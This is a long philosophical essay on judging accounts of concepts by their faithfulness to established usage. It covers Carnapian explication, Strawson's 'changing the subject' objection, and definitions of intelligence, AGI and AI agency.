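# Faithfulness to Established Usage as a Test of Philosophical Accounts, and Its Application to Agency in AI Systems

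## What is being tested when an account of a concept is checked against usage?

Philosophers judge an account of a concept partly by its faithfulness to established usage. An account states in general terms what it takes for something to fall under the concept, such as what makes a belief knowledge, a sentence true, or a being an agent. Established usage is the settled way a community of speakers applies a word and reasons with it at a given time. An account is faithful to the extent that it agrees with that usage. The proposal that knowledge is any strongly held belief would fail the test badly, because people ordinarily refuse to call a strongly held falsehood knowledge. Most philosophers would reject the proposal for that reason alone.

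How much this test proves depends on whether one compares words, concepts, or the things they apply to, and on what the account is meant to do.

### Word, concept and extension

A recent executive order changed the US government's word for a concept without changing the concept. On 29 September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute, and for now the new term means what the old one means in federal law. Section 3(a), reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, points to the existing statutory definition. That definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations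 or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. In federal usage, a program that recommends films was therefore "artificial intelligence" on 28 September and "Super Intelligence" on 30 September, though neither the program nor the class of things it belongs to had changed.

The same episode also supplies the reverse case. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that AI developers typically use "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. The film recommender is not such an intellect, so the word, with or without a space, now expresses two concepts, and a reader has to know who is using it to tell which is meant. When the California congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep the term for models at or near that high bar, he was siding with the developers'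 usage. The order also asked for draft legislation containing a new definition, so the concept in the statute could still change, but only Congress can enact a new definition.

The test uses evidence about words to assess an account of a concept. Before checking an account of agency against what people say about "agents", we therefore have to make sure they are using the word for that concept and not, for example, for real estate agents.

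The extension of a word or concept is the set of things to which it applies. Meaning is more than extension, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes three grades at which a definition can fit existing usage. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and sense-adequate if it gives the word the right sense. "Man is a laughing animal" fails at all three grades. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since somebody else could have been first. "Water is H2O" is also intensionally adequate if, as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held, nothing with a different chemical make-up could have been water. It is not sense-adequate, because people understood "water" for millennia before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

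So the claim that an account agrees with usage can be modest, meaning only that the account picks out the right actual things, or very strong, meaning that it identifies what those things must have in common. Philosophers often test definitions on imaginary cases because such a case can be an objection to the strong claim, though not to the modest one.

### Reporting, stipulating and improving

What a misfit with usage proves depends on the aim of the definition.

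Some definitions report how people use a word, and philosophers normally intend this when they define "know" or "free". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poor fit with existing usage is then an objection to the definition. Dictionaries also report usage, but more loosely. A dictionary entry only has to give readers enough to learn the word, and two entries for the same word can do this with different information, whereas a philosopher wants conditions that hold in every case. Both kinds of definition have to match usage, so a definition of "free" that misreports how people use the word fails even if it is elegant or useful.

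Other definitions stipulate a usage. The same encyclopedia makes up the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational by definition, and nobody can object that real raimexes are different. Comparing a stipulation with usage is just as pointless when the word is an old one. The mathematician's definition of "group" doesn't depend on what people say about groups of tourists, and a stipulation is no better for happening to match earlier usage. It can still be a bad stipulation if it is useless or if readers keep reverting to the older meaning. The executive order's definition of "Super Intelligence" is a stipulation, so Lieu's remark doesn't refute it but only objects to the choice of word.

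The remaining aim is to improve a concept that people already have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, and he asked that the new concept be similar to the old one as well as exact, fruitful and simple. An explication respects some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The standard example comes from set theory. An ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ is two things taken in a certain order, so that ⟨1, 2⟩ differs from ⟨2, 1⟩, whereas the plain set {1, 2} is the same set whichever member one writes first. Mathematicians need one principle to hold of pairs:

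⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

Mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The order is recoverable because the object that belongs to every inner set is the first component, and any other object in the inner sets is the second. (If there is no other object, the two components are the same.) The definition also implies that x is a member of a member of ⟨x, y⟩, which no one had associated with pairs. It would therefore be wrong as a report of what people meant by "ordered pair", but it succeeds as an explication, and W. V. O. Quine held it up as a model for philosophy, because it does everything that mathematicians had wanted ordered pairs to do.

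Astronomy has a case with more at stake for ordinary speakers. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a celestial body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. The definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* counts this as a largely unproblematic improvement, since it kept key aspects of the earlier usage and was much clearer. If the definition had also excluded Jupiter and Saturn, astronomers would have wanted a far better reason before accepting it. Faithfulness to usage is thus one consideration among several in an explication, and a bigger departure needs stronger reasons to justify it.

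Authors sometimes combine these aims. The logician Alfred Tarski presented his definition of truth as a suggestion for using the word "true" in a definite way, and added that he believed it agreed with everyday use. A mismatch with everyday use would refute that belief but not the suggestion.

Investigating the word "gold" is different from investigating gold, a distinction that goes back to John Locke. A chemist investigates gold itself, and what she finds out about its structure may surprise every competent speaker of English. She relies on usage to pick out which substance to examine, but whether her account of it is correct then depends on the substance. Whether philosophical questions are like this is disputed. Someone who asks what virtue is may want a clearer view of how people use "virtue", or may be after an ideal that is to some extent independent of what anyone says. The more an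 inquiry resembles the chemist's, the more room there is for speakers to be collectively wrong about some cases, and the weaker the evidence that a single mismatch with usage provides against an account.

### One definition and three men

We can test "a bachelor is an unmarried adult man" as a report of usage by asking whether people would apply the word "bachelor" to the Pope, a widower, or an unmarried man who has lived with his partner for twenty years.

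The Pope is an unmarried adult man, so he is a bachelor by this definition, but few people would call him one. If they are right not to, the definition is over-inclusive, meaning it covers something that usage excludes. A widower raises the same problem, because he is also unmarried but people call him a widower rather than a bachelor.

The definition can be revised to exclude the widower and the Pope, but a condition strong enough to exclude unwanted cases often excludes some wanted ones too. Defining a bachelor as an adult man who has *never* married excludes the widower, but it also excludes a divorced man whose friends say he is a bachelor again. If their way of talking is established, the revised definition is under-inclusive. Requiring that marriage be a real prospect for the man excludes the Pope, but it also excludes the man who decided long ago never to marry, for whom English has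 the set phrase "confirmed bachelor".

The man in the long partnership is a bachelor under the original definition, but his neighbours may well disagree about whether he is one. One says yes because there was never a wedding, another says no because he has been settled for two decades, and a third says "sort of". He is a borderline case, one on which usage has no settled verdict for a definition to contradict. A definition can still be more definite than usage is, and whether this is a fault depends again on the aim. A tax office needs a yes or a no, but a lexicographer who reported that English speakers firmly count this man as a bachelor would be misreporting them.

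A defender of the original definition could reply that the Pope may be a bachelor, and that people avoid saying so only because calling a man a bachelor usually suggests he might marry. "The Pope is a bachelor" would then be true but misleading. This reply has some merit, since a census-taker counting the bachelors of Vatican City would probably include him. It does not settle the case, but it shows that reluctance to use a word is weaker evidence that the word doesn't apply than a considered judgement that applying it would be false.

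The test so far has covered only the cases a word applies to, but people also draw inferences with words. Told that Tom is a bachelor, they conclude that he has no wife and that he would stop being a bachelor if he married. More loosely, they may conclude that he is available to date. An account can agree with usage about every actual case and still get these inferences wrong. Suppose a town clerk keeps a perfectly accurate register of the town's unmarried men. "A bachelor is a man whose name is on the clerk's register" picks out the right men in that town, but it implies that a man stops being a bachelor when the clerk crosses out his name, rather than when he marries. If the clerk forgot to cross out a name after a wedding, the definition would count a married man as a bachelor, so there is a possible counterexample even though there is no actual one.

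People can also agree on an account of a concept and disagree about a case. Two neighbours may agree that a bachelor has no wife and is unattached, but disagree about whether an unmarried man in a long partnership is a bachelor, because they differ on how much a wedding matters to being attached.

Inferences also help to explain why the Pope is a hard case for the word "bachelor". The strict conclusion that a man has no wife and the looser one that he might marry are both true of most unmarried men, so nobody has to decide which of them the word depends on. Only the strict conclusion is true of the Pope. Similarly, an account of agency might classify every animal and machine just as people do but be wrong about what follows from calling something an agent.

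### The paradox of analysis

Even a definition that met the strictest standard, by matching a word's meaning exactly, would not obviously be an achievement. C. H. Langford raised this difficulty in 1942 against G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who did much to make conceptual analysis central to British philosophy, and called it the "paradox of analysis".

Moore's example was that to be a brother is to be a male sibling. If the analysis is correct, being a brother and being a male sibling are the same thing. But then the analysis seems to amount only to "to be a brother is to be a brother", which is trivial, and it did not look trivial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem for explication as a dilemma. Either the result differs from the original concept, and one has explained some other concept, or it is identical to the original, and one knows no more than before.

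Moore admitted that he could not solve this. In his reply to Langford, quoted in *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis* (2009), he suggested that both statements must in some sense be about the expressions used as well as the concept of being a brother, but he did not develop the idea.

Moore had relied on a related thought four decades earlier in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he argued that nobody can define goodness in terms of such things as pleasure or desire. Someone can fully understand the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire, and still sensibly doubt it. Moore held that this would be impossible if the proposal merely stated what the word "good" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore* calls the merits of the argument questionable, because people can sensibly doubt a correct definition, especially one that relies on discoveries.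 For example, a person who had never studied chemistry could doubt that water is H2O without misunderstanding the word "water". A definition can therefore be open to sensible doubt and still get every case right, actual and possible. The easiest way out of the paradox is to require only that a definition get every case right, and not that it have the same sense as the term it defines.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had another answer to the paradox. As 3:16 AM's *Note On Philosophical Perspectives By Wilfred Sellars (6)* reads him, a good analysis makes explicit the role that a concept plays in a practice governed by rules. People can follow a rule without being able to state it, as native speakers often do with grammar. An analysis that matches usage exactly could therefore be informative, and the paradox would give no reason to depart from usage.

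This seems right, but it will not satisfy a philosopher who wants a definite concept. A complete account of how people use "bachelor" would have to record that the neighbours are unsure whether the man in the long partnership is one. If usage has gaps, a perfectly faithful account of it has the same gaps, and closing them requires going beyond usage.

Carnap's method of explication does not count divergence from the old concept as a failure. Some scholars think the paradox of analysis led him to this method, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that debatable because he never gave solving the paradox as his goal. Michael Beaney's *Sinn, Bedeutung and the Paradox of Analysis* describes a position between copying a concept and replacing it, in which ordinary understanding constrains an analysis that aims to extend or refine that understanding for particular purposes. Faithfulness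 then becomes a matter of degree, and an author who departs from usage must give readers a reason.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung asks that an account of agency be faithful to the established usage of the notion in science, philosophy and everyday talk. An account that deviates from typical usage should have theoretical advantages large enough to justify the deviation.

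## How far may a good account depart from usage, and what can justify the departure?

Dung's requirement leaves open what counts as a theoretical advantage and how to tell whether one is large enough to justify departing from usage. Most philosophical discussion of these questions goes back to Carnap, who described explication most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

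### Carnap's method

In Carnap's terms, an explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. Before proposing an explicatum, a philosopher has to clarify the explicandum informally, with examples of the use she means and of uses she wants to set aside. Someone explicating "true" might say that she means the word as in "a true sentence", not as in "a true friend". Carnap regarded this clarification as part of stating the problem, and he complained that philosophers often skip it.

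Clarification alone can settle a good deal. Carnap found that the rival theories of probability of his day were mostly about two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and how often an event occurs in the long run. "The probability that the butler did it" concerns the evidence against the butler, whereas "the probability of throwing a six" may just concern how often sixes come up. A theory of long-run frequency therefore doesn't have to fit what people say about the butler.

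The word "confirm" needed the same treatment, and Carnap at first failed to give it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, he later separated two explicata. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for its probability given evidence E. Then:

E absolutely confirms H if P(H | E) is above some chosen threshold.

E incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H).

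Suppose a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 to 15 per cent. The test incrementally confirms that she has the disease, but does not absolutely confirm it if the threshold for absolute confirmation is 50 per cent.

This distinction removes a paradox that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945, in which plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that every statement confirms every other. In one version, a wet street lends some support to "the street is wet and the moon is made of cheese", since half of that statement has turned out true. Evidence that supports a statement also supports whatever follows from it, so the wet street supports the claim that the moon is made of cheese. The argument fails because neither kind of confirmation makes both assumptions true. The first holds for incremental confirmation, because seeing the wet street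 makes the combined statement more probable than it was. The second holds for absolute confirmation, because a consequence is always at least as probable as the statement it follows from.

Once the explicandum is clear enough, the author proposes an explicatum and judges it by Carnap's four criteria, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Similarity:** people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have used the explicandum.
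- **Exactness:** the author states the rules for using it exactly enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to formulate many universal statements, which are empirical laws for most concepts and theorems for logical ones.
- **Simplicity:** its definition, and the laws that connect it with other concepts, have a simple form.

Carnap ranked simplicity last. He noted that scientists do well with many complicated concepts and prefer the simpler of two only when both achieve about the same. His ranking of the other three criteria is less clear. He once wrote that greater precision was the only essential requirement, which seems to rank exactness first. But Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, argues that precision matters mainly because it usually makes a concept more fruitful, since it is hard to derive a testable prediction from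 a vague statement. One of Carnap's own examples supports this reading. Psychologists sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of a test, then dropped the concept despite its exactness because they found no laws connecting it with other quantities.

Carnap thought that an explicatum could be more or less satisfactory, but not correct or incorrect, because the explicandum is inexact and so there is no precise fact for the explicatum to match. The same concept can therefore have several good explicata.

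### Fish and warmth

Carnap took the old everyday word "fish" to mean any animal living in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that Carnap called "Piscis" to keep the two apart. A member of Piscis lives in water, is a cold-blooded vertebrate, and has gills throughout its life. The last condition excludes whales, and also frogs, which have gills only as tadpoles.

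This change did more than settle doubtful cases, because zoologists reclassified whales, which had been clear examples of fish. Carnap's explanation was that the animals in Piscis have many more properties in common than animals that merely live in water. Much of what an anatomist learns about a herring's heart also holds of a cod's and, roughly, of a shark's, but not of a whale's, which is built like a cow's. A zoologist can therefore predict much more about an animal from knowing that it belongs to Piscis than from knowing only that it lives in water.

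Justus calls the example dated because biologists now exclude mammals from Piscis mainly on the basis of ancestry rather than bodily features. But a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a herring, so any group that consists of one ancestor and all its descendants must include the cow if it includes the lungfish and the herring. A biologist who accepts only groups of that kind has to either break up Piscis or include cows and whales in it. Carnap's justification for departing from everyday usage was good for a science that classified animals by shared features, but it is weaker for one that classifies them by descent.

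Temperature departs from usage in another way, by sometimes contradicting our judgments of warmth. People called things warm or cold, and one thing warmer than another, long before scientists introduced a scale of degrees. The object that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature, but a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. A bath may feel hot to someone who has just come in from the snow and tepid to someone who has been sitting by the fire. Carnap observed that we have grown used to relying on the thermometer when its reading conflicts with what we feel.

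Using temperature in place of felt warmth is justified because temperature figures in a great many laws, such as those about how gases expand, while felt warmth figures in very few. Habit alone would not be enough to justify the change. Temperature even helps to explain cases where the two disagree. Metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster.

Neither replacement abolished the older concept. A nurse who asks a patient whether he feels cold is asking about a sensation, not a thermometer reading. An explicatum only has to be better for the purpose it was introduced for. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected, however, that introducing one merely changes the subject.

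### How similar is similar enough?

Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted" between explicandum and explicatum, but he never said how large they could be. His phrase "most cases" suggests counting, but it isn't obvious what to count. If the everyday concept of fish covered every animal living in water, it included crabs, squid and jellyfish, and Piscis leaves out most of those animals. Carnap himself wrote that the two concepts "do not even approximately coincide" (quoted in Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015, *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*). So his best-known successful explication fails his own requirement, unless "most cases" means most of the cases that matter for the explication's purpose.

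In 1968 Joseph Hanna proposed the stricter requirement that an explicatum apply to everything the explicandum clearly applied to and to nothing the explicandum clearly excluded, leaving only the borderline cases open to decision. This requirement is often sensible, but it is too strict as a general rule. A tax office may decide either way whether an unmarried man in a twenty-year partnership is a bachelor, but it should not count husbands as bachelors. Whales, however, were clear cases of fish, so Hanna's rule would have forbidden Piscis, which excludes them.

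Nelson Goodman had already suggested, in 1951, comparing whole systems of concepts instead of single ones. The new concepts should be related to one another as the old ones were, a condition he called extensional isomorphism. Arithmetic shows why this idea is attractive. Starting from the empty set ∅, Ernst Zermelo identified each number with the set whose only member is the number before it, which makes two {{∅}}. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, which makes two {∅, {∅}}. These are different sets, so at most one could be what people had always meant by "two", and it seems silly to ask which. Both definitions work because arithmetic requires only a sequence arranged as the numbers are, and each produces one.

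But different kinds of things can share a structure. An endless row of houses has the same arrangement as the numbers, so a match of structure does not show that someone has explicated number rather than position in a row. A single concept such as hardness also has little structure to match until one brings in related concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap acknowledged Goodman's proposal but thought that the choice of a similarity test should depend on the explication in question.

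### Conditions set in advance

Georg Brun has turned this flexibility into a procedure. Before proposing an explicatum, a philosopher writes down what would make it similar enough for her purpose. She may list cases it must include or exclude, the logical form it must have, or how it must relate to other concepts.

Brun illustrates this with the hardness of minerals. An explicatum of "harder than" should make diamond harder than most other minerals and should not make talc hard. If one mineral is harder than a second, and the second is harder than a third, the first must be harder than the third, and no two minerals may each be harder than the other. Mineralogists also want a test that is easy to carry out and works on all minerals. Friedrich Mohs's scratch test, on which one mineral is harder than another if it leaves a visible scratch on the other, meets these conditions very well. It falls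 slightly short for minerals that resist scratching better in some directions than in others. But a proposal that made diamonds soft would have failed, however many laws it supported. So a counterexample can be decisive even though the general criterion of similarity is vague.

Conditions of this kind also appear in a recent discussion of feasible computation, meaning what a computer can work out within reasonable limits. Computer scientists usually explicate it as the class P, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, set two conditions for any explicatum. Everything feasible must be computable, and some computable things must not be feasible.

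Though they look weak, these conditions rule out a natural rival to P. The rival defines a problem as feasible if, for every input length, some reasonably small circuit solves it. If the right answer depends only on the input's length, a trivial circuit is enough for each length, either one that always answers yes or one that always answers no. This is true even if no program could work out which lengths get a yes. The rival definition therefore counts some uncomputable problems as feasible.

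P meets both conditions but fits ordinary judgements imperfectly. It includes too much, because some of its problems need n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could complete even for an input of length two. The corresponding class for problems with answers longer than yes or no arguably excludes too much. Many people would call it feasible to compute Fibonacci numbers, since each is just the sum of the previous two. But "one million" takes only 20 binary digits to write and the millionth Fibonacci number takes nearly 700,000, so writing down the answer alone takes too many steps to qualify.

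Ladha and colleagues are not much troubled by the over-inclusion. They observe that the problems in P that people care about mostly need low powers, and that the power often falls as mathematicians find better methods. For linear programming, which means maximising a quantity under linear constraints, the power fell from about 4 to about 2.4. They acknowledge that this is an observation about the problems studied so far, and conclude that such considerations support P but are not conclusive. They also argue for P because the class stays the same under many changes to the type of computer one assumes.

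An author who writes the conditions down first can still choose ones that her favourite proposal will meet. Dutilh Novaes and Reck find it unsurprising that Tarski's definition of truth passed the test he had set for it. They don't accuse him of rigging the test, because it presumably captured what was already central to the concept, for example that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. But this defence works only if the conditions themselves agree with usage, and someone has to check that too, preferably before anybody knows which proposal will meet them.

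### When similarity and fruitfulness conflict

For Dutilh Novaes and Reck, the conflict between similarity and fruitfulness is built into explication. They take an explicatum to be fruitful when it yields knowledge that people could not have got from the explicandum, or could have got only with much more difficulty. An explicatum exactly like the explicandum would yield nothing new. The mismatch is therefore the aim of explication and not just a tolerable side effect, which is why they call explication inherently paradoxical.

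They also point out that explications can follow one another, each starting from the result of the last. Greek debaters used many kinds of argument, including analogies and examples. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument covered only those whose conclusion follows of necessity. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises in which every sentence has one of four forms, such as "All A are B" or "Some A are not B". Each step made the concept more exact but excluded some arguments. Someone who compares each new concept only with the one before it could easily miss how far the series has moved from ordinary argument.

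The charge of paradox is convincing for "fish", where the gain came from redrawing the boundary. It is less convincing where people learn something new about a class whose boundary doesn't change. When chemists discovered that water is H2O, they learned a great deal that the everyday concept could not have taught them, and the water in rivers and kettles still counted as water. Dutilh Novaes and Reck could rightly reply that the chemists' concept still differs from the everyday one in what people can find out with it, but that difference doesn't justify misclassifying things. To defend a particular misclassification, an account's author has to show that it produces the gain, not just that fruitful concepts must differ from the old ones somehow.

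Ecologists face this conflict in practice. The old idea of a balance of nature was too vague to test, and Justus compares two ways ecologists have defined the stability of an ecological community more exactly.

Mathematical ecologists often use Lyapunov stability. Let x(t) be a list of the population sizes of the species at time t, and let x* be the list at equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if:

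for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if |x(t₀) − x*| < δ, then |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ t₀.

For any band around the equilibrium, however narrow, populations that start close enough to the equilibrium will always stay within that band.

Field ecologists more often use a measure that David Tilman proposed in 1999. It divides the average total biomass of the community by the amount by which the total fluctuates:

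S = (sum of the species' average biomasses) / √(sum of their variances + sum of their covariances)

If two grasses each average 50 grams per square metre with a variance of 100, and they vary independently, S is 100/√200, or about 7. If one grass tends to flourish when the other does badly, with a covariance of −80, the variance of their total falls by twice that amount, from 200 to 40, and S rises to 100/√40, or about 16. The meadow as a whole then fluctuates less, although each grass fluctuates as much as before.

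Tilman's measure is easy to apply, because ecologists only have to weigh plants, but it leaves out disturbance. A meadow that has never been through a drought might score very well and then die off in the first dry summer, and it would be strange to have called it stable. Justus thinks that a response to disturbance is probably indispensable to the concept, so Tilman's measure may fail on similarity. Lyapunov stability describes a response to disturbance and has a well-developed mathematical theory, but it is very hard to check in the field. Accurate models of real communities are rare. Without one, an ecologist would have to watch the populations indefinitely after a single disturbance, and the weather would keep disturbing them during that time.

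The two explicata are fruitful in different ways, one for theory and the other for measurement, so the choice is not just between similarity and fruitfulness. Justus sees no need to choose, since Carnap's method allows several explicata of one concept. He also proposes to widen the notion of fruitfulness. Biology and psychology may have few strict laws, so he thinks a concept should get credit for making hypotheses easier to test, quantities easier to measure or theories easier to unify. That is reasonable, but it makes advantages easier to claim, because nearly every proposal will improve on the old concept in at least one of these ways.

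### Intelligence, human and artificial

Two papers from 2026 use Carnap's criteria to compare definitions of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that covers both people and machines. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact and simple but would fail Carnap's criterion of similarity, because nobody thinks being intelligent means running fast.

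IQ is a harder case. The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. He knew this definition was narrow but accepted it for the sake of research, and IQ has been very useful in the study of human beings. But the definition implies that infants and cats have no intelligence, because they cannot take the tests. It also implies that people have become more intelligent at a rate many scholars find unbelievable, because average scores have risen by 5 to 25 points per generation.

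Chen holds that a definition is inadequate if it does badly on any one of the four criteria. This seems too strict about simplicity, which Carnap used only to choose between otherwise equal candidates. Applied to similarity, Chen's rule means that a definition that departs too far from usage is inadequate, however fruitful it is.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a machine intelligence as broad as a human being's, and people disagree about what exactly would count as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the definitions into five families by what they measure and scores a representative of each as low, partial or high on five criteria:

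| What the definition measures | Testability | Generality | Explicitness about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Replacement of human labour | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Position on a scale of levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Match with human mental abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
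| Efficiency in learning new skills | high | high | partial | high | partial |

A separate audit, which produces no score, records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it, who can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rules.

Similarity is not among the five criteria. Aguilera Briones argues that generality and the standard of comparison cover it, because breadth and comparison with human beings define the everyday idea of general intelligence, but offers no study of how people use the term to support this. Even if this is right, a definition could score high without comparing machines to people, because the standard of comparison can be anything precise, and Aguilera Briones says explicitly that it need not be human.

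A definition could say that a robot has general intelligence if it scores 8,000 points in a decathlon, with or without human guidance. This definition has a clear test, ten events fixed in advance, an explicit position on autonomy and a precise standard. If sprinting, jumping and throwing count as different enough domains, and the rules don't change, it could score high on every criterion. Yet it would be no closer to what people mean by intelligence than Chen's 100 metres.

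The table also shows that the criteria do little to help choose between definitions that score about equally well. The rows for matching human mental abilities and learning new skills efficiently are identical, though these are quite different achievements. Aguilera Briones refuses to total the scores, arguing that a total would hide the disagreements the table is meant to expose. The scores are also relative to one purpose, settling in public whether a given system counts as AGI. Someone who wanted early warning of dangerous systems could tolerate false alarms and would weigh the criteria differently. Only Aguilera Briones has scored the definitions so far, and acknowledges that others might score them differently.

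### Can the advantages be measured?

Dung's requirement seems to call for weighing the size of a departure against its advantages, but both are hard to measure. Carnap's definition of fruitfulness suggests measuring the advantages by counting universal statements. But he never explained how to count them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and one such statement can yield any number of others. If all Piscis have gills, then so do all Piscis in the Baltic, and all Piscis in the Baltic that hatched on a Tuesday. The size of a departure depends on whether one counts species, individual animals or the occasions on which people use the word.

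Some advantages of a revised concept can be measured. Dutilh Novaes and Reck illustrate fruitfulness with simple formulas that psychologists use for prediction. One is the Goldberg Rule, which uses a personality test to classify psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70 per cent of cases, while experts are right in 55 to 67 per cent. If a revised concept of psychosis improved treatment by a similar margin, its defenders could state the gain exactly, but they would still have to argue about how many clear cases it was worth reclassifying to achieve it.

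Chen points out that only the future can show whether a definition is fruitful, because that depends on how many theories come to use it. Zoologists had used piscis for generations when Carnap praised it, whereas someone proposing a new account of agency can mostly offer only predictions about how useful it will be.

Whether the advantages are in proportion to the departure therefore has to be argued case by case. The most useful comparison is with the nearest alternative that departs less from usage. If zoologists put whales back among the fish, many of their generalisations about hearts, gills and body temperature would need an exception. They lose nothing comparable by keeping eels in Piscis, even though eels look like snakes. A concept that excluded eels as well would still be much more fruitful than "animal living in water", but this would not justify excluding them. Similarly, a philosopher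 whose account counts thermostats as agents needs to say what she would lose by leaving them out.

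## When does a revised account change the subject?

A revisionary account knowingly departs from usage. Even if it has every advantage its author claims, a reader who asked about the old concept may complain that the author has answered a different question. P. F. Strawson made this complaint against Carnap in 1963.

### Strawson's argument

Strawson compared explication to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Behind the joke is an argument, which Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

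1. A typical philosophical puzzle arises when we reason with our ordinary concepts and arrive, by steps that all seem sound, at a conclusion that seems unacceptable.
2. To solve the puzzle, we have to find the mistaken step, or show that the conclusion is acceptable after all, and also explain why things seemed otherwise.
3. Scientific concepts serve narrower purposes than everyday ones, so once we have replaced the everyday concept with a scientific one we can no longer construct the puzzle.
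4. The fact that we cannot construct the puzzle with the new concept doesn't tell us what went wrong when we reasoned with the old one.

Therefore, replacing the concept does not solve the puzzle.

Pinder illustrates this with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that just one of the two people is wrong. So the plate seems to be neither warm nor cold, and to have no such property. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "high temperature" and "low temperature", the argument fails, because a thermometer can show whether Jessica or Luke misjudged the temperature. But this doesn't show that either of them was wrong about whether the plate was warm, or explain why it was tempting to think that neither was.

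Strawson did not object to physicists using the concept of temperature in physics. He also allowed that a new concept could help with a puzzle if it stayed close to the ordinary one. For example, we might define a warm object as one that would feel warm to a typical healthy person at room temperature. If Jessica and Luke disagree about whether an object is warm, they then cannot both be right, though both may seem to be because each has a fair claim to be typical. Strawson thought that a solution like this succeeds mainly by explaining how the ordinary word "warm" relates to typical people's sensations, and that the new definition adds little to that explanation.

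### Carnap's reply and two later verdicts

Carnap replied that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, pointed out that this is because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson's philosopher, however, is puzzled by the ordinary concept itself, which is the pocketknife in Carnap's analogy.

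Carnap also had a better argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, and that if such a problem disappears when we use more precise terms, it was never genuine. The puzzle about the plate may be like this. Perhaps "warm" sometimes stands for a property of the plate and sometimes for a sensation, and the argument seems sound only because we confuse the two. The concept of temperature might help us notice this, but a discovery about the word "warm" would then solve the puzzle, and that is the kind of solution Strawson asked for.

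Justus thinks that Strawson's objection confuses describing concepts with improving them. Philosophers should study how people use a concept when they want to describe it, and Carnap left room for this in the clarification that comes before an explication. But if they want to improve the concept, they have no reason to count every departure from usage as a failure. In Justus's view, Strawson expected intuitions about our present concepts to show how we ought to think, and such intuitions have a poor record of showing this.

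This is a good defence of the zoologists, who wanted a better classification of animals and were not puzzled by the word "fish". It is less effective against the fourth premise. A person puzzled by Jessica and Luke's plate may not want a better concept of warmth. She wants to know where her reasoning went wrong, and she cannot learn that from a better concept.

Pinder thinks the answer depends on the details of the case, and illustrates this with an old sceptical argument. Some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience, so a woman sitting in her armchair apparently doesn't know that she isn't dreaming, and therefore doesn't know that she is sitting in an armchair. Suppose a philosopher replaces the concept of knowledge with one that counts a belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. The woman's belief may then be knowledge even if a dream could have been just like her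 experience. Pinder thinks this changes the subject, because the philosopher hasn't explained why the woman seemed not to know.

It would be different if the philosopher kept the ordinary concept alongside the new one. She could then argue that the two are alike in the relevant respects, so what is true of the new one is also true of ordinary knowledge. Maher argued this way about confirmation. Using a precise concept of confirmation, he proved that a law's positive instances do not always confirm it, even without background evidence, although it seems obvious that a black raven confirms "all ravens are black". He then put the proof back into ordinary terms to see whether it was still convincing.

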